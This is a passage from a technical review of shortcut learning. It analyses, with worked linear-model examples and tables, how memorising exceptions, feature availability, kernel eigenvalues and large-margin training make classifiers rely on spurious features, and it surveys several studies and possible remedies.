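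$$900\,(1-u-v)^2 + 100\,(1-u+v)^2 + \rho\left(u^2 + \frac{v^2}{25}\right).$$

| Spike height ρ | Core, u | Background, v | New typical input | New exception | Stored for each training exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.49 | 1.49 |

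All five models fit every training label exactly. The model with ρ = 1,000 would score 90% on an i.i.d. test, but 50% when the background is unrelated to the label. It gets every new exception wrong. The value it stores for each training exception is larger in magnitude than the label, because it also has to cancel the background's contribution.

The model predicts the wrong sign for new exceptions once ρ passes 474, which is 4.7 times the number of exceptions. The sign also depends on the scale of the spurious feature. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1,000, the prediction for a new exception would be 0.17, which is weak but has the right sign.

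Bayat and colleagues used a logistic loss with a vanishing weight penalty rather than squared loss. On data that a linear model can separate, this training leads to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. In this example, that classifier is the same function as the exact fit, because the model partly stores every training label and so could not make its weights smaller by pushing any output beyond 1.

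### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem of Bayat and colleagues covers a linear model trained with cross-entropy loss and a weight penalty κ. It assumes that κ tends to zero and n to infinity, slowly enough for κ that κ√n still grows without limit, and that p is above 0.501. The model then classifies all training examples correctly, and its behaviour on new inputs depends on the noise:

- If σ tends to zero, the probability that the model predicts y tends to 1.
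- If σ stays above some positive value, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m), where m = pn is the number of typical examples, the probability that the model predicts a tends to 1.

In the second case, the model labels every new input by its background, whatever animal it shows. The condition d ≫ log n makes the noise vectors of different examples nearly perpendicular. The condition on γ ensures that the model learns the spurious feature faster than it can memorise the typical examples one by one. In the worked example, this condition requires ρ to be well below 25 × 900 = 22,500.

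The stated conditions seem to leave out a lower limit on d. For example, σ = 1, γ = 5 and d = (log n)² satisfy both conditions as n grows. With 100,000 examples, this gives about 133 noise coordinates and 10,000 exceptions. A linear model can't store 10,000 arbitrary labels in 133 numbers, so the exceptions would keep producing errors, and the model should end up relying more on the core feature than on the spurious one. The last step of the proof relies on an earlier theorem by Puli and colleagues, which may supply the missing limit. The proof also treats both features as noiseless. If the core feature were noisy, even a model that used only that feature would make some mistakes on new inputs.

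This doesn't undermine the mechanism, but it limits the claim to cases where the noise has enough room for the model to store the exceptions easily. The amount of room needed depends on the number of exceptions.

A regression experiment in the same work shows that a memorising component can also be too small. The model had to fit a curve to labels with random errors. Without noise coordinates, it bent the curve through every label and predicted badly. With σ = 0.0001, it learned the curve well and stored the label errors as narrow spikes. With σ = 0.001, it learned only part of the curve and stored the rest. A tenfold increase in σ makes the spikes a hundred times higher, so this change amounts to increasing a ridge from a useful size to one that is too large.

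Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores on the Waterbirds photographs and found that, after ordinary training, the scores were higher in the minority groups. This is weak support for the account, because a model's predictions on examples from any small group tend to depend more on those examples' own labels. The network in a study by You and colleagues had not even fitted many of its minority training examples.

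### Larger models and minority groups

The idea that spurious features and memorisation work together predates this model. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how model size affects performance on minority groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they trained a ResNet-10, widened up to 96-fold, to tell blond hair from other hair. Hair colour correlates with gender in the training data. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the output of a pretrained network.

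The models were trained with reweighting, which scales each example's loss so that all groups count equally. The table shows the highest error of any group.

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks large enough to fit all labels | 0% | Rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
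| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all labels | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing by average error alone would have picked the models that did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land.

This result depends on reweighting. Without it, worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models don't avoid spurious features by themselves. A small model can't fit every example, so with reweighting, training trades some accuracy on the majority for fewer errors on the minority. This trade-off disappears when a model can fit every example. Sagawa and colleagues point out that, for linear models with logistic loss, training leads to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights.

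Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues supported the role of the spurious feature. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them typical, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, or made the groups the same size, larger models did better on the worst group as well.

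Their explanation is that training favours models that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise the constant fraction of the whole dataset on which that feature points to the wrong label. They proved a version of this for a linear model with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise coordinates. The worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise coordinates, but can be below 1/4 with none and with reweighting. The theorem's conditions are extreme, though. It requires at least 100 exceptions, and at most one training example in 2,001 can be an exception, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples.

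A model can memorise more examples than it needs to if that gives it a smaller norm. In the setup of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature predicts every label, so a classifier that relied on it would have nothing to memorise. Training still selects a classifier that relies on the background, and the norm explains this while the number of memorised examples does not. In the worked example with ρ = 1,000, the classifier that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of 1. The selected classifier has a squared norm of 0.28, including the weights that store labels, because the background's larger scale lets a small weight on it fit most of the examples.

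The more recent *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ordinary training, without reweighting, and proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature. Some reliance can lower the error on new draws from the training distribution, so choosing models by an i.i.d. test may favour those that rely on the feature.

### Keeping a spurious feature without memorising

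Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use a spurious feature even when the core feature is simple and always predicts the label correctly. If both features take values of ±1, all four combinations appear in training, and the core feature always equals the label, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, however strongly it correlates with the label. This is the noise-free case of Bayat and colleagues. Yet a max-margin classifier trained on handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background" did worse on reversed backgrounds as the correlation between background and label in training rose.

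They found two reasons. One they call a geometric skew. On real images, a classifier that uses only the core features needs larger weights to separate more examples, perhaps because bigger samples contain harder ones. Let W_all be the norm it needs for all the training examples and W_min the norm it needs for the exceptions alone. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

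$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{W_{\min}}{W_{\text{all}}}} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{W_{\text{all}}}{W_{\min}} - 1.$$

If fitting the exceptions takes only 1% of the norm, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then changes the output by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. As before, the model uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and fits the exceptions with little norm. In a high-dimensional model, the fit to the exceptions may depend largely on details peculiar to those few images.

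The second reason, a statistical skew, involves no memorisation. On the four-point data, gradient descent approaches the classifier that ignores the spurious feature, but very slowly. With exponential loss, p = 0.9 and both weights starting at zero, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is 0.17 at time 1,000 and still 0.08 at time 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that on any such task without a geometric skew, this ratio shrinks only as 1/ln t, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

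One experiment tested whether imbalance alone makes networks rely on a spurious feature. It started with a balanced dataset and copied the examples whose spurious feature matched the label until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies add no new inputs, so the max-margin classifier stays the same and there is nothing extra to memorise. Yet a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature when trained on the unbalanced version. A model may therefore fail on exceptions without having memorised any examples.

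### Interpolation against invariance

A model is invariant to a spurious feature if changing only that feature does not change its predictions. Bayat and colleagues connect their harmful case with "malign overfitting", a term from a 2022 workshop paper by Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon. The workshop paper's title claims that interpolation and invariance are "fundamentally at odds".

The worked example supports a weaker version of that claim. An invariant interpolant exists, since a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the background fits every label, but training does not select it. Solving for v shows that the background contributes nothing only if the spike's height is zero or there are as many exceptions as typical examples. Otherwise, any memorising component, however small, makes the minimum-norm interpolant depend partly on the background. If the core feature were noisy, an invariant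 model would also have to memorise every label that the feature mispredicts, which would increase the conflict between invariance and fitting every label.

Under squared loss, an explicit ridge penalty adds to ρ, so it pushes the model further towards the background. Giving up the exact fit therefore does not restore invariance by itself, but it leaves training errors on the exceptions, which reweighting can then act on. This fits the earlier finding, which Sagawa and colleagues cite, that reweighting helps networks with strong regularisation but not standard networks that reach zero training error.

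### Networks that go on to learn the rule

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report almost the opposite of what these theories would suggest. Their inputs are sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to use the parity of the largest number instead. They varied r, the fraction of the 16,384 training sequences where the shortcut gives the right label, and tested on 2,048 sequences where it is always wrong, so a network that follows the shortcut scores 0%.

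They trained small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. They used 30 random starts for each setting and trained each run for 15,000 passes through the data. They tested each run every 100 passes and counted it as a success if it got all 2,048 test sequences right at any check.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
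| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A stronger spurious correlation made the two-layer networks much more likely to succeed. At r = 0.9, they first behaved as the theories predict, with accuracy quickly rising to almost perfect on typical sequences and falling to nearly zero on exceptions. After a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes, most runs began to get the exceptions right too, without losing accuracy on typical sequences.

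The result also held when the shortcut was the parity of the first number. In a version with three classes, based on the remainder after division by 3, the first number gives the right label a third of the time by chance. Moving r away from this chance level in either direction helped. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 0% of runs when r was at chance, 90% when it was 0.5 and 93% when it was 0.15.

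When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the best two-layer setting reached only 27%, while a one-layer network reached 50%. In the original task at r = 0.9, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached a perfect score with stronger weight decay, but only 6 of them kept it.

### What the gradient ratio measures

Chou and Hoang attribute their result to what they call shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut fits the typical examples with high confidence, those examples have close to zero loss and produce almost no gradient. The exceptions still produce large gradients, which can cause the network to reorganise. Chou and Hoang report that at r = 0.9, exceptions produce roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as typical examples.

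Chou and Hoang calculated this figure by dividing the norm of the average gradient on held-out exceptions by the norm of the average gradient on held-out typical sequences. At r = 0.9, the training set has nine typical examples for every exception, so a ratio of 9 means the two groups contribute equally to the total gradient. A cosine of −1 means their gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

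| Network | r | Ratio at which the groups balance, r/(1 − r) | Measured ratio | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −0.95 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | −0.98 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | −0.50 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 9.0 | 16.8 | −0.08 |

In the one-layer networks, the gradients from the two groups seem to cancel, so training makes no further progress. The match with r/(1 − r) also suggests that these networks had not memorised their training exceptions. If they had, those exceptions would produce almost no gradient, and nothing would keep the held-out ratio close to 9.

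In the two-layer, two-head networks, the exceptions contribute nearly twice as much to the total gradient as the typical examples. But this is an average over runs that varied widely (the ratio of 16.8 has a standard deviation of 12.7), and it comes from the end of training, after most runs had succeeded. It therefore can't show that a larger gradient caused the success. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

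Another plausible explanation is that the shortcut rewards a network for partial progress. Half of the numbers from 0 to 19 are even, so without an added correlation, knowing the parity of any four numbers in a sequence doesn't help predict the parity of the sum, and a network gets no reward for learning part of the rule. To use the shortcut, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, which the full rule also requires. Chou and Hoang's measurements agree with this explanation. On their scale for how well an attention head encodes parity, where 0.87 is the maximum, the two-layer, two-head networks were at 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest (r = 0.9) and stayed near 0.29 at r = 0.5. This explanation would also account for why correlations in either direction helped.

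### Memorising the exceptions or learning from them

Once the shortcut has fitted the majority, exceptions supply most of the remaining error in both settings, but that error changes different parts of the model. In the worked example, suppose only the k exceptions still have errors, all of the same size. By the earlier gradient-flow calculation, the core feature's output on each exception grows at a rate of k times the error, and the stored value for that exception grows at ρ times the error. With k = 100 and ρ = 1,000, the stored value corrects ten times as much of the error as the core feature does.

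More data can reverse this even if the correlation stays the same. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of exceptions to 1,000 and changes the prediction for a new exception from −0.28 to 0.61. The number of exceptions therefore matters as well as their share. Chou and Hoang's training sets contained about 1,640 exceptions at r = 0.9, and their networks were small, so storing them all may have been difficult.

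The relation between the two features probably matters too. Learning to detect a grassy background doesn't help a model learn the shape of a cow, whereas computing the parity of one number is a step towards computing the parity of the sum. Unlike the linear model, a transformer can also build new features late in training if something still drives the change, but memorising the exceptions early would have removed most of that drive.

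These explanations are hard to tell apart on present evidence because a model's score on new exceptions doesn't show whether it fitted the exceptions in its training data. Scoring the model on both would distinguish the main cases.

| Exceptions in the training set | New exceptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The model uses the spurious feature and has memorised the exceptions |
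| Wrong | Wrong | The model uses the spurious feature without memorising |
| Correct | Correct | The model has learned a rule that covers the exceptions |

A direct test would be to give Chou and Hoang's networks the kind of noise that Bayat and colleagues used, for instance by attaching a random code to each sequence. The code would be unrelated to the label but would make each sequence easy to recognise. If two-layer networks then no longer learned the rule at r = 0.9 while fitting all their training exceptions, easy memorisation would be the cause.

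## Why the spurious feature is fitted first, and when that causes failure

A model can keep a spurious feature by memorising the exceptions to it, but this doesn't explain why training favoured that feature, even when a core feature predicts the label better. Researchers have proposed that the spurious feature is easier to extract from the input, that it has a larger eigenvalue in the network's kernel, or that it allows large margins with small weights. These proposals overlap a good deal, and differ mainly on whether the preference lasts after training has converged, and on which data it does.

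### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is whatever makes a model use the feature more than its predictivity justifies.

Hermann and colleagues used a synthetic task to vary how well a feature predicts the label separately from how large it is in the input. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean yμ, so a larger μ makes the feature more predictive, and μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. Among examples with the same label, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. To make an input, the researchers multiplied each number by an amplification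 factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two results. Amplification changes a feature's size but not how well it predicts the label.

Even the best possible classifier gives the spurious feature some weight. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the spurious one 85%, the optimal weights on the two hidden numbers are in the ratio 0.66 to 0.27, whatever the amplification. Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers and scored how closely its decisions followed each one. The score runs from −1 for a network that follows only the core feature to +1 for one that follows only the spurious feature. Because the optimal classifier also uses the spurious feature, they defined a network's bias as its score minus the optimal classifier's.

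The networks were mostly eight-layer MLPs trained on 3,200 examples with squared loss. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. At a predictivity of 85% and 64-fold amplification, the bias toward the amplified feature grew with the number of layers. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks, and a single hidden layer of such units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also relied more on a feature that was easy to decode than on one that Hermann and colleagues had scrambled with several layers of a random network.

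### What the theory says about linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks through their neural tangent kernels, and concluded that linear networks have no availability bias while ReLU networks do. A ReLU network's fitted function is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A spurious feature with a predictivity of 85% would then need only 1.24 times the amplification of a 90% core feature for the network to be more sensitive to it, while one with a predictivity of 60% would need about five times. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they use the variance of 1 from the experiments, while the derivation assumes a very small variance and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative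 of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

The linear result is narrower than it sounds. In the limit that Hermann and colleagues study, the linear network's output is proportional to

$$a_s^2\mu_s z_s + a_c^2\mu_c z_c,$$

where z is a hidden number and the subscripts stand for spurious and core. This function does give more weight to an amplified feature. Their sensitivity measure asks how much the shape of the fitted function changes when one rescales a feature, and in this limit the linear kernel allows only one shape, so the answer is always zero.

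The linear networks in the experiments were probably close to unbiased simply because their inputs varied in only two directions, which made 3,200 examples more than enough for least squares to find the optimal weights at any amplification. By contrast, the inputs to the linear models in the previous section had many noise coordinates, and those models readily relied on the spurious feature.

### Availability in photographs

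One natural way to amplify a feature in an image is to enlarge it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image, and the colour of each shape encoded one feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as they enlarged it. When the circle's amplification was four times the square's, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the unusual background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. They infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, that explanation would be circular, because the networks' heavy use of the background would be both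 the evidence for its availability and what availability is supposed to explain.

Changing the images gives better evidence. Enlarging the bird made the networks rely more on it, as did blurring the background, adding noise to it, turning it grey or removing patches of it. These changes also affected what the network relied on when only the output layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 was trained, though pretraining reduced the reliance on the background.

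### Large clusters and large eigenvalues

We can use the kernel to measure a feature's availability without looking at what a trained network does. Amplifying a feature by a factor of 64 multiplies its contribution to a linear kernel by 4,096, and patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. Lim and colleagues show that the number of examples can have the same effect as amplification. They model the inputs as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where cluster k contains a fraction π_k of the data and has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. The network is linear, so its kernel is the inner product of two inputs, and the training set is large enough to treat as a continuous distribution.

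Their first proposition gives the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Each eigenfunction is an inner product with a fixed direction v. Applying the kernel replaces v by the average of x(x · v) over the data, which is

$$\Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2\Bigr)v + \Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}\Bigr)v.$$

If v is an eigenvector of the second matrix with eigenvalue a, the kernel's eigenvalue is therefore σ² + a, where σ² is the average variance. The eigenvalue a is large when v points towards a large cluster. If most of the data belong to clusters that share a spurious feature, the direction of that feature has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns the feature early.

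The second proposition concerns the weights after convergence under squared loss. When the cluster means are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster k has magnitude

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

When the cluster means have length 1 and the variance within each cluster is σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If the variance were zero, both weights would be 1. The imbalance therefore remains after training only because inputs vary within each cluster. This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed a very small variance, found little bias in linear networks.

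Lim and colleagues note that a longer mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight. Even when the weight falls, the contribution to the output at the cluster's centre still grows, because it is the weight times the length of the mean, and this product always increases with the length.

### A numerical case

Consider the cows and camels of the previous section again. The core feature is +1 or −1 and the background is +5 or −5, and the two agree in 90% of the training data. This time, leave out the separate noise coordinates and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of the two features. The four combinations of animal and background are then four clusters, and the matrix of their means is

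$$\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 25.65, in the direction (0.16, 0.99), which is almost pure background, and 0.35, in the direction (0.99, −0.16), which is almost pure core feature. At σ² = 0.1, the model learns the background direction 57 times as fast as the core direction.

After convergence, the model has learned a share a/(a + σ²) of what it would learn in each direction without input noise. This is the earlier share formula with σ² as the ridge, since input noise adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error. The next table compares the accuracy of the core feature alone with that of the fitted model. Predicting from the background alone would be right 90% of the time in training.

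| Noise variance σ² | Accuracy of the core feature alone | Share learned, background direction | Share learned, core direction | Accuracy on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 98% | 41% | 47% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 26% | 18% |

The model learns the background first and most completely in every row, but this does almost no harm in the first row. In the second row, the model gets more than half of the exceptions wrong even though the core feature is the better predictor. In the last row, the background is the better predictor in training, so favouring it is reasonable. A large eigenvalue therefore predicts the order of learning much more reliably than it predicts failure.

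This model's average outputs match those of the earlier memorising model with ρ = 1,000σ², but the cause is different. This model cannot memorise labels, so it also gets its training exceptions wrong.

### Evidence from ReLU networks and ResNet-18

Lim and colleagues used a two-layer ReLU network to test the second proposition on four clusters of points in a plane. Giving two of the clusters more data tilted the boundary in their favour when the clusters were wide, but did not move it when the clusters were very narrow.

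For larger networks, they define the availability of a list of labels g as

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^{\top}K\,g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where K is the network's tangent kernel on 500 training examples and ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is high when g lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. On digits with an added corner patch, widening the patch from 1 to 7 pixels raised the availability of the patch label, in line with the results of Hermann and colleagues on the size of shapes.

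The evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues built a "shortcut label" by giving each group of test images the class that a pretrained ResNet-18 predicted for most of them. For Waterbirds, this label counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is on water. The shortcut label was more available than the true label, but after 1,000 updates with cross-entropy loss the average difference was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The network's test predictions agreed with the shortcut label about 83% of the time and with the true label about 82%. This one-point advantage is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the shortcut label to match the predictions.

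The imbalance between classes is also a confound, which Lim and colleagues partly identify. Most training images show landbirds, so a network can begin by labeling every image a landbird, and the shortcut label is closer to this constant answer than the true label is. In a version with smaller birds and no pretraining, a label based only on the background had lower availability than the true label, but the network's test predictions were closer to the background label.

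In one set of training photographs, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, and the colour-based label had the higher availability for that network. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal, and the true label had the higher availability for this one. So availability depends on what a network has already learned as well as on the images.

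### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask, as Nagarajan and colleagues did, why a model relies on a spurious feature when the core feature completely determines the label. Learning speed can explain the start of training, but they object that it does not explain why the network doesn't learn the better feature later.

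Their explanation uses the margin, which is the output multiplied by the label. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, which pushes training on separable data towards the max-margin classifier. The inputs have the same three parts as those of Bayat and colleagues. Here the core feature equals the label exactly, B is the scale of the spurious feature, and the noise has variance 1. The input has d coordinates in total, and k of the n training examples are exceptions. The theorem of Puli and colleagues states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if n > N₀ and

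$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\,k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature more influence than the core feature. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

The proof compares the sizes of the weights. When B is large, a classifier can use the spurious feature with only a small weight on it, but using that feature alone gets the exceptions wrong. The classifier can correct them by multiplying each exception's noise vector by its label, adding up the results, and using γ times the sum as its weights on the noise. This raises the margin of each exception by about γd and changes the margins of other examples by only about γ√(kd). When d is much larger than k, a classifier that combines the spurious feature with these noise weights needs smaller weights than any classifier that relies mainly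 on the core feature.

In an experiment with 1,000 examples, 300 coordinates, B = 10 and about 100 exceptions, the linear model fitted all its training data. It classified about 90% of new typical inputs correctly, but only about 30% of new exceptions. Puli and colleagues stress that this model has fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not require an overparameterised model.

The theorem's conditions are much more restrictive than the experiment's. When n is 1,000, the probability bounds in the proof require about 30,000 coordinates per exception, while the experiment had three per exception. The theorem applies with fewer coordinates than examples only if fewer than one training example in 40,000 is an exception. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes.

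### A loss that controls the margin

Puli and colleagues propose replacing the preference for large margins with a preference for equal margins. They prove that, when d < n, a linear classifier that gives every training example in their task exactly the same positive margin uses only the core feature. This is because each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, so there are more equations than weights, and random noise almost never satisfies the extra ones.

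They test four loss functions that fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. The simplest, which Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier proposed under the name spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared output:

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\bigr) + \lambda f(x)^2.$$

A model that uses the spurious feature gives typical examples larger margins than exceptions, so a penalty on large outputs reduces reliance on that feature. On the linear task, training with this penalty reached 100% test accuracy, while plain cross-entropy stayed below 50%. A two-layer network gave similar results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on two photograph datasets and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

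| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Range of the four changed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and Puli and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings. But all four losses improved on cross-entropy in all three datasets, which is decent evidence that margins matter. Much of the worst group's error remained, so margins are unlikely to be the whole cause.

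Plain cross-entropy also did over 20 points better on CelebA with a well-chosen learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing. The best network came from the thirteenth pass through the data, when its training loss was still about 0.4, so it may simply have stopped training before it memorised the exceptions.

### Does the preference survive margin control?

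Lim and colleagues reply that large margins cannot be the only cause. They consider the squared-output penalty as its strength λ goes to infinity. All outputs then shrink towards zero, where the slope of the logistic loss is the same for every example. The ratios between the weights approach those of a model trained with squared loss, and only these ratios affect the decision boundary. With squared loss, the penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ, which does not move the boundary. If a model trained with squared loss favours the spurious feature, controlling the margin will not stop it from doing so.

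The two results are compatible because they concern different data. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature has no noise and there are more examples than coordinates, so minimizing squared loss also produces a model that uses only the core feature. In the cow-and-camel case with σ² = 0.5, minimizing squared loss produces a model that gets more than half of the exceptions wrong, and a very strong penalty on the output would produce the same boundary. The outcome depends mainly on whether the core feature varies within each cluster, as it nearly always does in photographs.

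Equal margins also don't guarantee that a model will get new exceptions right when it has enough spare capacity to store labels. The exact fits in the previous section all had equal margins, but some got every new exception wrong. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are no longer unique in this case, so something other than equal margins has to determine which one the model learns.

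Hermann and colleagues found that their networks showed a strong bias under squared loss, which is further evidence against a purely margin-based account.

| Core feature | Capacity to store exceptions | Why the model favours the spurious feature | Effect of controlling the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | It learns the feature first and drops it slowly | Speeds up a correction that would happen anyway |
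| Perfect | Some, but fewer coordinates than examples | Large margins are cheaper with the spurious feature | Can remove the preference |
| Perfect | More coordinates than examples | A small norm favours it, even with equal margins | No guarantee |
| Noisy | Any | Squared loss itself gives it weight | May reduce the preference but not remove it |

Availability matters throughout the table, because a feature's scale affects both its eigenvalue and the size of the weight it needs. But no linear account explains why Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks trained on the same data. There is only a partial theory of that result, for two-layer ReLU networks.

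### Correlation, use and failure

A model can favour a spurious feature without failing, as the row for σ² = 0.1 showed. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out when a training correlation makes a model use the spurious feature and when that use causes errors. The model has two inputs, a core feature and a spurious feature, each +1 or −1. The core feature has correlation γ with the label, and the spurious feature has correlation r. A feature with correlation c matches the label with probability (1 + c)/2. The classifier is logistic regression with a ridge penalty, in the limit of unlimited data.

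| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Core feature perfect, r in training between 0 and 1 | The spurious feature gets a positive weight, but the core feature gets a larger one and there are no errors on any test |
| Core feature noisy, r in training above γ | The classifier follows the spurious feature alone |
| As above, and r at test below γ | It does worse than the core feature would |
| As above, and r at test below 0 | It does worse than chance |

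When the core feature is noisy, Li assumes that its errors are independent of the spurious feature's errors. Once the classifier follows the spurious feature, its error is higher than the core feature's by (γ − r)/2, where r is measured at test time.

Li's simulation fixes γ at 0.55 and sets r to 0.8 in training, so the core feature predicts the label correctly 77.5% of the time and the spurious feature 90%. With enough training data, the classifier follows the spurious feature. It then scores 85% on a test with r = 0.7, above the core feature's 77.5%, but only 35% on a test with r = −0.3.

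The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other models. Li's two features have the same scale and there are no noise coordinates, so availability and memorisation play no role. If the spurious feature has a larger scale, the classifier can switch to it while the core feature is still the better predictor, as in the cow-and-camel case with σ² = 0.5. If there are also noise coordinates, a classifier can fail on exceptions even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as Puli and colleagues found.

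The distinction between using a feature and failing because of it does carry over, and it affects how one should read a test score. The score depends on how far the tester weakened or reversed the correlation, so two tests of one model can give very different numbers. It is more useful to report accuracy separately for typical inputs (A) and exceptions (C). If a fraction q of the inputs in some new setting are typical, and the model does equally well within each group there, its accuracy will be

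$$qA + (1 - q)C.$$

The linear model of Puli and colleagues is about 90% accurate on typical inputs (A) and about 30% accurate on the rest (C), so its expected overall accuracy is 84% when nine tenths of the inputs are typical, 60% when half are, and 36% when one tenth are. The last figure is consistent with their test, where a tenth of the inputs were typical and the model scored below 40%.

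## Choosing a remedy

A remedy for memorised labels may leave a model's reliance on a spurious feature unchanged or increase it. Remedies also differ in the information they need. A weight penalty requires only a choice of strength, but other remedies require group labels, a description of the spurious feature, a small clean dataset or new training examples.

### Limiting capacity

The table shows how three changes affect the fit in the fixed-kernel calculation, for a label pattern with eigenvalue λ = 100 and a memorising component with spike height ρ = 100.

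| Change | Learned by the structured component | Stored by the memorising component | Left as training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ridge of 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Stopping when half the error remains | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Spike height cut to 10 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

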